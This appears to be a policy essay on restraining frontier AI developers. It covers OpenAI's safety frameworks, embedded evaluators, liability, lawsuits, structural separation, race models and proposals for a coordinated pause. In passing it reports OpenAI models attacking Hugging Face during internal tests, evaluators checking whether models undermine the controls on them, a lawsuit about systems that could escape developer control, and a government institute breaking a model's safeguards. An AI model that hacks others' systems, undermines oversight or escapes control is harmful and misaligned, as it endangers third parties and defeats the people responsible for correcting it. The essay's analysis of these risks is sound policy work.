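Both OpenAI documents define the highest level of hacking ability in the same words. A model reaches it if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. Only the voluntary document requires OpenAI to stop development when a model reaches this level. When OpenAI decided in August 2026 that its Astra models might have reached it, the company paused some of its training. If it had carried on, it would have broken its own policy but probably not the framework that California can enforce.

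Not For Private Gain calls the newer framework "watered-down", which is mostly fair. But the newer framework counts much smaller disasters and covers manipulation of public opinion, which the older one does not track. OpenAI (2026) says the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes practices that go beyond the law. A company may reasonably want to keep its legal commitments narrow while the science is changing. Still, OpenAI can weaken its strongest safeguard without breaking SB 53. Its agreements with two attorneys general give the public some further protection, but other developers have signed nothing similar.

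Legislators could remove this incentive by deciding themselves what a framework must contain. For instance, they could require every developer to pause training when a model reaches a stated level of hacking ability, until an outside body has approved the safeguards.

### The assessors inside OpenAI

Such an outside body would need to see what happens inside the company. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that it would admit staff from Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

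Altman promised in September that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access". Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to that. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a critic of the arrangement complained that none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. If Apollo's team hears from an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

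Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers its computing costs and lends it equipment and office space. Transluce writes its own report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The OpenAI Foundation's Safety and Security Committee will receive the full version. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may not require Apollo to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. However, Apollo may publish what it learns from OpenAI employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Both organisations can tell the public how these limits affected their conclusions.

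OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). This is common practice in computer security and prevents criminals from using a flaw before the company fixes it. The ban on publishing results about internal models is harder to justify, because the models that attacked Hugging Face were internal at the time.

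Goodfire, by contrast, studies the inner workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks much like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

An experiment in India shows how much it matters who chooses and pays an auditor. In *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues studied factories in Gujarat, where the law required polluting factories to hire their own auditors. For a random group of factories, the researchers assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and had other people check some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit. The factories then cut their pollution.

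The six companies in the White House accord will each hire their own auditor, an arrangement that worked badly in Gujarat. Illinois, whose audits begin in 2028, could avoid this problem by assigning the auditors itself and billing developers for them. A government could also send its own staff. The US nuclear regulator stations inspectors at every nuclear power plant, gives them free access to the site, and moves them after several years so that they don't get too close to the people they inspect.

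### Making developers pay for harm

Inspectors and auditors need some idea of which precautions to look for, but liability does not require officials to know this in advance. A company that has to pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to find the cheapest effective precautions itself, including some that no regulator would have thought of.

Under ordinary negligence law, a victim must show that the developer failed to take reasonable care. That is hard when the industry has few agreed standards and the developer holds the evidence. The published frameworks may help, because a victim's lawyers can point to a precaution that the developer promised and did not take. Under strict liability, which Aguirre favours for the most dangerous systems, the victim would not have to prove carelessness but would still have to prove that the developer's model caused the harm.

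Neither rule works fully when the harm exceeds the company's assets, as happened in Japan's nuclear industry. Japanese law made the electricity company TEPCO liable without limit for accidents at its Fukushima plant, and required it to have ¥120 billion of insurance or similar cover. In 2016, the government estimated that compensation, clean-up and decommissioning after the 2011 disaster would cost ¥21.5 trillion, about 180 times the required cover. The state had to lend TEPCO money to pay victims, and in 2012 it put in ¥1 trillion of capital and took a majority of the votes, so the company came under public control anyway, but only after the accident.

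The United States requires its nuclear operators to share the cost of accidents. Each must buy about $500 million of insurance per site, and if an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors contribute, up to a total of about $16 billion. This gives operators a financial reason to care about each other's safety. A similar pool for AI developers could cover a serious cyberattack, but $16 billion is less than 0.02% of the $100 trillion catastrophe in the earlier example. Under the American system, Congress would decide how to compensate victims for losses above the cap. A cap can help an industry attract investors, but it leaves the largest losses with the public.

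### Asking a court to stop development

Courts can also order a company to stop before anyone is hurt, which avoids the problem of a defendant too poor to pay. On November 12, 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked a California court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, Swenson reports. The OpenAI Foundation is also a defendant, so nonprofit control did not spare OpenAI from the suit.

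The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which lets private parties seek an order against unlawful business practices. According to Bot Mutiny, they list five such practices:

- letting AI systems improve themselves repeatedly
- developing AGI or superintelligence
- releasing advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks
- releasing systems that hack other people's computers
- releasing systems that can escape their developers' control

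The hacking claim looks easiest to connect to existing law, since unauthorised access to computers is already illegal. No statute forbids developing AGI, so the plaintiffs also argue that the companies' conduct is a public nuisance, the legal category for activities that endanger the health or property of a whole community. They quote the companies' own leaders, including Dario Amodei, who estimated a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly".

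The plaintiffs also have to show that the companies' conduct has already cost them something. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the threat, an argument California's Supreme Court accepted from a doctors' association in 2023. Even if they show this, a judge may hesitate to halt an industry that Congress and the state legislature have chosen to allow. The judge would also have to decide what counts as a new model and when the companies had made their systems safe enough to resume, with far less expert help than a regulator would have.

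In September, Florida made a narrower request in its own suit against OpenAI, asking a judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. According to a Reuters report that Bot Mutiny summarises, an OpenAI spokesperson said the company paused training its most capable models after that filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards. A lawsuit may therefore influence a developer before any ruling, although OpenAI had other reasons to pause, including the Hugging Face attack. The courts had not ruled on either request by mid-November.

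Developers who slow down together face a legal risk. A lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow AI development. Companies would have a much better defence if a law required them all to take the same precautions.

### Splitting models from other businesses

Structural separation is a legal rule that forbids a company from running two lines of business whose interests conflict. In *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman (2024) divide the AI industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. They worry that a company active in several layers can favour its own products and keep rivals out. Among other remedies, they suggest forbidding companies from combining certain layers. For example, a cloud provider could not own a model developer, or a model developer could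 not compete with the businesses that build applications on its models.

A strict version would force Google to give up either its cloud business or its Gemini models. Lawmakers would also have to decide how to treat part-ownership. Amazon and Google each sell computing to Anthropic and own more than a tenth of its shares, and Microsoft has a similar relationship with OpenAI.

One precedent is the Glass-Steagall Act of 1933, which separated American banks that took deposits from firms that sold new stocks and bonds to investors. Lawmakers feared that a bank would sell the public bonds from a failing company so that the company could repay its loans from the bank. But Randall Kroszner and Raghuram Rajan (1994), in *Is the Glass-Steagall Act Justified?*, found that bonds sold by banks in the 1920s had defaulted less often than similar bonds sold by specialised firms. Investors apparently knew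 about the conflict of interest, so the banks had to offer them safer bonds. Buyers of AI are less able to protect themselves because they cannot easily judge a model's safety, and much of the harm would fall on other people.

Glass-Steagall also shows how a separation can weaken over time. From 1987, regulators let banks earn a small share of their income from selling securities, and later raised the limit. Congress repealed the main restrictions in 1999, a year after Citicorp merged with an insurance and investment group.

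The telephone company AT&T is a closer comparison, because it owned Bell Labs, one of the world's best research laboratories. The US government sued in 1949 to separate AT&T from its equipment manufacturer. In a 1956 settlement (a consent decree), AT&T kept the manufacturer but agreed to stay out of almost every business except telecommunications. It also had to license its existing patents, about 7,800, to other American companies for free. Bell Labs had invented the transistor, but AT&T could not enter the computer business. When Bell Labs researchers later created the Unix operating system, AT&T licensed it cheaply to universities.

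Martin Watzinger, Thomas Fackler, Markus Nagler and Monika Schnitzer (2020) studied the free licences in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*. They compared how often other companies' later patents cited Bell's patents with how often they cited similar patents that the decree did not affect. Innovation based on Bell's patents rose and stayed higher for years, largely because of young and small companies. But it did not rise in telecommunications, where AT&T still controlled the market and could keep competitors from selling what they made with the patents.

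This suggests that an AI developer could stay out of applications and still do excellent research if it had a steady income. AT&T had one because it was a regulated monopoly whose telephone customers indirectly paid for Bell Labs. A model developer that could not sell applications would still have to compete to sell access to its models. It would face less pressure from advertising and product launches, but the application companies would pass some of that pressure on. For example, if users preferred chatbots that flattered them, those companies would look for models that did so.

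A split would also do little about catastrophic risk, because the owners of a separate model developer would still bear only a small part of the harm from a disaster. The company would probably have fewer assets than a conglomerate like Alphabet, so it could pay less to victims. Structural separation is therefore a better remedy for concentrated power, Narechania and Sitaraman's main concern, than for unsafe development.

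### Who would write and enforce the rules?

Sceptics of regulation doubt that legislators can resist an industry with so much money. New York's RAISE Act is some evidence for their view. The bill the legislature passed in June 2025 allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones, and banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Companies lobbied against it, and the version the governor accepted cut the fines by 90% and dropped the ban.

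AI companies do not all want the same rules, which makes regulatory capture a little harder. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz helped fund Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million that opposes strict state laws. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports AI regulation. Developers can also gain from supporting laws that codify what they already do, as OpenAI would if Congress adopted its proposal. Such laws may be good policy, but they are unlikely to change the companies' behaviour much.

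Officials also know less about frontier models than the people who build them, and governments can rarely match those people's pay. But a government can still hire capable people, as Britain's AI Security Institute showed when it quickly broke through the safeguards on GPT-5.5. The institute lacked proper access to the final version. A law could give regulators that access, whereas OpenAI's assessors depend on the company's consent.

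The objection that developers will move away is weaker for rules about sales than for rules about research. The EU's duties apply to any model that a company offers in Europe, wherever the company trained it, so a developer can escape them only by giving up European customers. Companies sometimes do withhold products, as Meta did in 2024 when it kept new image-processing models from European users because it found the rules unpredictable. A ban on training frontier models would be easier to avoid, because a company could move the work to another country and sell the results from there.

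Regulation can protect the largest companies from competition, because they can spread the cost of lawyers and auditors over more sales. In *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers in the week after the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. The websites dropped small suppliers more than large ones, and concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%.

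The American states tried to prevent this by reserving their main duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. Safe Superintelligence had no product as of July 2026, so these laws would not require it to publish a safety framework, however capable its models became. A charity funded by donations would also be exempt. If research does move away from commerce, lawmakers will need to base these duties on models' capabilities instead of developers' revenue.

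## Does separation help if rivals keep selling?

A laboratory that stops selling, or slows down to take more care, may lose its place to competitors that do neither. Anthropic used this argument when it dropped its promise to pause. If the argument is right, changing who owns one developer would do little for safety unless something also restrained the others. Models built by economists and philosophers support the argument only under certain conditions.

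### A nonprofit competing with a company

Soon after OpenAI's board failed to remove Sam Altman in 2023, the economist Joshua Gans asked whether the nonprofit laboratory OpenAI's founders had planned could have worked. (Gans is not the Gan who modelled three racing laboratories.) He assumed, in the nonprofit's favour, that a safe version of AGI is possible and cheap to make, and that some funders will give up profit to get it.

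Gans's *Would OpenAI's High-Minded Goals have ever worked?* describes a race to develop AGI between a nonprofit and a company. The nonprofit wants people to use as little unrestricted AGI as possible. It sells only safe AGI, and its sales must cover its costs. The company wants profit and may sell a safe version, an unrestricted version or both. The loser of the race decides whether to develop AGI anyway, and then the sellers compete on price.

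Suppose there are 120 possible customers. Sixty would pay $10 for either version. Another 40 would pay $10 for the safe version and $16 for the unrestricted one. The last 20 want only the unrestricted version and would pay $9.

A company with no competitor would charge $10 for the safe version and $16 for the unrestricted one. It would earn $1,240, and 40 people would use the unrestricted version. A nonprofit with no competitor would earn at most $1,000, from 100 buyers of the safe version. The company has more to gain from developing AGI first, so it can spend more on the race, and Gans expects it to win.

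Suppose the nonprofit arrives first anyway and charges $4. The company can still earn $540 by selling the unrestricted version to 60 people at $9. Competition has lowered the price enough for the last 20 customers to buy, so the nonprofit has made the problem worse by raising the number of people using unrestricted AGI from 40 to 60. It also earns only $240. If it charged more than $4.50, the company would undercut it and take every customer. To win over the 40 who prefer the unrestricted version, the nonprofit might have to pay each of them more than $6, because the company could cut its own price almost to zero.

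The nonprofit could still succeed if AGI were expensive enough to develop. If it cost $700, a company that came second would stay out, because the $540 it would earn would not cover that cost, and the nonprofit would have the market to itself. If it cost $300, the company would enter and the nonprofit could not break even. Gans thinks entry is more likely, and that a nonprofit that expected it would not try hard to develop AGI first.

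He has softened the conclusion slightly. His 2023 working paper, *Can Socially-Minded Governance Control the AGI Beast?*, concluded that the nonprofit had "neither the incentive nor ability" to reduce the use of unrestricted AGI once it faced competition. The 2025 version in *Management Science*, *Can Socially Minded Governance Control the Artificial General Intelligence Beast?*, concluded that the nonprofit could reduce that use only at "a prohibitive financial cost".

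### What Gans's result depends on

The company must be free to sell unrestricted AGI. If a tax or lawsuits added $7 to the cost of each unrestricted sale, a company without competitors would earn more by selling only the safe version. A lasting technical lead would help the nonprofit if it made catching up cost more than $540. Shared norms could also help. If customers came to distrust unrestricted AGI, they would pay a smaller premium for it, and the company would have less reason to offer it.

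Gans also assumes that the harm comes from products people use, but OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during OpenAI's own tests. A more careful laboratory would cause fewer such accidents whatever its rivals were selling.

Finally, the nonprofit in the model has to sell something, but a laboratory without products could give its safe design to companies. In the example, a company with no safe version would sell unrestricted AGI to all 120 customers at $9. If it also had a safe version, it would sell the unrestricted one to only 40. Gans accepts that an organisation like OpenAI might make it a little easier for companies to offer safe products, though he thinks lasting safety would need a global project run by governments. If companies cannot easily develop a safe version themselves, giving them one could be the most useful thing a nonprofit does, and it is close to what LawZero hopes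 to do.

### When caution costs a team its lead

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the race to build AGI without customers or prices. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety builds AGI first. If its safety level is 0.2, it has a 20% chance of success and an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The model also includes enmity, which measures how much a team minds losing, from 0 (it does not care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

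Suppose two teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.5, each knows the other's capability, and enmity is 1. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.5, its score would be 0.2. The follower could then win by choosing 0.29, which would give it a score of 0.21. It would prefer the resulting 71% chance of disaster to certain defeat. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.2, the size of its lead, because then the follower cannot overtake it even by dropping every precaution. At that level, the chance of disaster is 80%.

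The winner's safety level is its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If enmity fell to 0.5, the same lead of 0.2 would allow a safety level of 0.4. The follower's dislike of losing limits the leader's safety level, so replacing a greedy leader with a charity would not help if the charity still insisted on winning.

But suppose the charity convinced its rival that it would take full precautions whatever happened. The charity's score would be −0.3, so the rival could win with a safety level just under 0.8. The charity would lose the race, but the chance of disaster would fall from 80% to about 20%.

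A third team with a capability of 0.45 would reverse this. Once the charity dropped back, the other two would race each other while only 0.05 apart, and the chance of disaster would rise to 95%. So in this model one developer's restraint helps if its closest competitor is well ahead of everyone else, but does harm if several competitors are close together, which looks more like the present industry.

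The model leaves out a lot, including regulators, and assumes that precautions always slow a team down. It also gives an odd result about openness. The table shows the average chance of disaster when enmity is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

| Number of teams | Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own | Everyone knows every team's capability |
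|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 80% | 83% |

Knowing each other's capabilities makes the race more dangerous because close competitors can see how much safety they have to give up. This is a reason to be cautious about publishing capability scores, but it applies to teams with no agreement to slow down. Gan cites a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh in which hidden capabilities make a shared slower pace harder to maintain, presumably because nobody can tell who is cheating.

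### The effect of more competitors and more money

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model a race in which each firm divides its resources between speed and safety. They find that splitting the same total among more firms shifts resources towards speed and makes AGI more likely to be disastrous when it arrives. They report no case in which this kind of competition makes the race safer.

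Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it raises or lowers the danger depends on the number of firms. When there are few, each expects to gain from AGI on average and spends part of any extra money on safety, so the danger falls. Above a critical number, firms race even though they expect AGI to do more harm than good, and extra money increases the danger. This complicates the case for cutting laboratories off from investors, because if only a few are racing, having less money could make them less careful.

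Dziuda explained that firms would race towards something they expected to be harmful because a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they might as well try to win. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) similarly finds that a firm gains no protection by waiting if it expects the same disaster from a rival's system as from its own, so a bigger disaster does not slow the race. Fudenberg and Koh partly disagree, because in their model a high enough risk rules out endless racing.

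Bueno de Mesquita and his two co-authors also found that one firm can slow the others. If a firm makes a believable commitment to caution, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave every firm better off, according to the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the three work. A publicly supported project that put safety first could have a similar effect.

Separation could help by making a developer's promise to pause believable. Anthropic could rewrite its own pause policy when competition became fiercer. A promise would be much harder to escape if an independent body with no shares in the company could enforce it. However, the promise works only if competitors respond to it, and they may instead see a chance to get ahead.

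### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's 2018 Charter warned that late-stage AGI development could become a race without time for adequate precautions. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI promised "to stop competing with and start assisting this project". The details would be left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding within two years.

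In the race model, a follower joining the leader would be very valuable because the leader would then have no reason to cut its precautions. Armstrong and colleagues consider mergers the most helpful way to reduce the number of teams.

The promise is hard to enforce because OpenAI decides whether a rival is close enough to AGI and whether it is "value-aligned". Executives who have spent years competing with another company may never think it deserves their help. The promise was still on OpenAI's website when Felstead (2025) quoted it in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, but OpenAI is not known to have acted on it. The promise's legal standing has probably weakened, because the company OpenAI set up in 2019 owed its main duty to the Charter, while the restructuring agreements tie its successor to a mission statement.

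Those agreements might also help revive it. If OpenAI's board treated whether to assist a rival as a safety issue, the directors would have to ignore the loss to shareholders. But investors would dispute that reading, and so might employees whose shares would lose most of their value.

### Slowing everyone down together

By 2026 the leading companies were talking less about standing aside for each other and more about slowing down together. On June 4 Anthropic called for a way to pause frontier development worldwide. According to Quartz (2026), the company said that several leading laboratories in different countries would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to check that the others had stopped. Anthropic admitted that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos" and that anyone who continued in secret could take the lead.

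In late July more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI research, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter. By Mowshowitz's rough count in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, nearly 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, along with about 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's. SpaceX's AI business was notably absent.

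Its position soon changed, at least in public. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on September 12. Musk was among the leaders who said development needed to slow down. Huamani and Chan (2026) point out in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* that each company could in theory slow down whenever it liked. They list competition, profit and opposition from President Trump among the obstacles to a joint slowdown.

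Altman told the United Nations Security Council on September 23 that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable, whether people put it at 10% or 0.1%, and that companies should not train a model without a strong case that it would stay under human control. He called for rapid reporting of incidents and for common standards for testing models and assessing their risks, so that countries could compare evidence and check compliance. He also said that being in a race did not excuse rash decisions, and that OpenAI had slowed down alone before and would do so again (Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells UN Security Council OpenAI will slow down*).

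OpenAI paused some of its training in August, but said this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products", and it released GPT-6 Astra in early September. This shows that a developer can delay some work alone, but not that it would give up its position to rivals.

Anthropic is more explicit about needing company. Mowshowitz reads its IPO filing as accepting outside evaluators on its own but making the rest of its pacing plan depend on the whole industry. By his account, the filing also presents AI that improves AI as the core of the business plan and warns that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Dario Amodei has since proposed that the law limit exactly this. His second essay on pacing sets out five principles, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*:

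- required risk assessments
- testing and auditing
- outside evaluators with the same access as employees
- a speed limit that would stop AI from fully taking over its own improvement
- a way to pace the frontier as a whole

A company can consistently want a limit for everyone while refusing to accept it alone. Bueno de Mesquita said that companies may support common rules because such rules reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety. Their support is therefore weak evidence of public spirit. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its IPO days before its June proposal. A slowdown that kept the leading companies in their current order could benefit their shareholders.

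A company's lobbying is a better test of its position than its speeches. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) announced in September 2026 that OpenAI would push for mandatory national safety rules based on what models can do. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Alex Bores, a New York legislator, accused the company of working in several states to weaken or defeat requirements for outside audits.

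Most of these proposals do not yet specify who would have to stop doing what. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* is more concrete, starting with a temporary legal ban on making frontier models more capable, including those that companies use only internally. One way to enforce the ban would be to require companies to use all their computing power to run existing models, so they could keep selling while their research stopped. A pause can therefore separate research from commerce while protecting commerce, and the heaviest burden would fall on a laboratory like Safe Superintelligence, which has no customers.

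### When competitors may agree to slow down

American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to produce less, which could easily cover an agreement among developers to delay their next models. Customers or rivals who proved that such an agreement had harmed them could recover three times their losses. Felstead also sees legal risks if developers divide up the market or share commercially sensitive information while working together on safety. An OpenAI employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* named antitrust as one of the difficulties.

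Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In the 1970s a society of American engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court ruled against it in 1978 because competitors may not decide for themselves that competition is bad for the public. The society was a nonprofit, so giving up profit would not by itself protect a laboratory either. OpenAI's promise to stop competing could face the same problem, since it depends on agreements with the rival it would assist.

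The law still leaves room for cooperation. A company can decide on its own to slow down, and competitors can jointly ask the government for a rule that binds them all, which partly explains why so many of the 2026 proposals are addressed to Washington. Sharing methods for finding dangerous behaviour carries much less legal risk than agreeing on release dates. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

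In 2024, Anthropic asked for official guidance on what developers may agree to. That same year, the two federal antitrust agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants either Congress to protect certain safety agreements, using existing laws on joint research and information sharing as models, or the agencies to publish new guidance. Either would help, but an exemption should be narrow because companies could use safety as an excuse to keep prices high and new competitors out. That worry is behind the lawsuit accusing four developers of illegally agreeing to slow down, and it is reasonable, though the lawsuit itself may be weak.

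### If other countries carry on

An American law would not bind developers in China. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September 2026 that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that if China pulled ahead in AI, nothing else would matter. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, who in 2024 called hopes for an international safety treaty "fanciful". He argued that governments that took AGI seriously enough to fear it would also see that military dominance was at stake.

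People who accept this usually describe a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that description. It argues that racing is more dangerous and less rewarding than its supporters think, and that when one side races, its opponents become more likely to race too.

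To illustrate the disagreement, suppose a country values winning at 100, a shared success at 70, losing at 40 and a disaster at 0. Suppose also that the risk of disaster is zero if the country and its rival are both careful, 20% if only one races and 50% if both do.

| | Rival is careful | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Country is careful | 70 | 32 |
| Country races | 80 | 35 |

Racing is better in both columns, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. But if racing alone carried a 40% risk, racing against a careful rival would be worth only 60, less than the 70 from being careful too. Each country would then want to be careful as long as it trusted the other to do the same. So the more dangerous a government believes racing to be, the more it should focus on checking what its rival is doing rather than on beating it.

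Checking compliance would be difficult. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that some experts compare the task to nuclear arms control. Computers, however, are easier to hide than missiles. By the earlier estimate, many of Anthropic's recent models each took less than about $140 million of computing to train, an amount a government could easily hide in its budget. Inspectors would probably have to count chips and visit data centres. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, thinks an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to start with.

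Chinese developers are close behind American ones. The researcher Sebastian Raschka estimated in December 2026 that the best downloadable model, which was Chinese, trailed the best commercial American models by about three months. In October, Epoch AI estimated a gap of six to seven months in hacking abilities. A long American pause would therefore give up the lead unless China paused too, whether the American laboratories were charities, companies or government agencies.

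That objection is much weaker against short delays. A developer six months ahead can spend two months on extra tests and still be ahead. If downloadable models will give criminals a dangerous ability within six months whatever American companies do, those months are best spent repairing the systems they could use it to attack, as Anthropic tried to do with Claude Mythos Preview.
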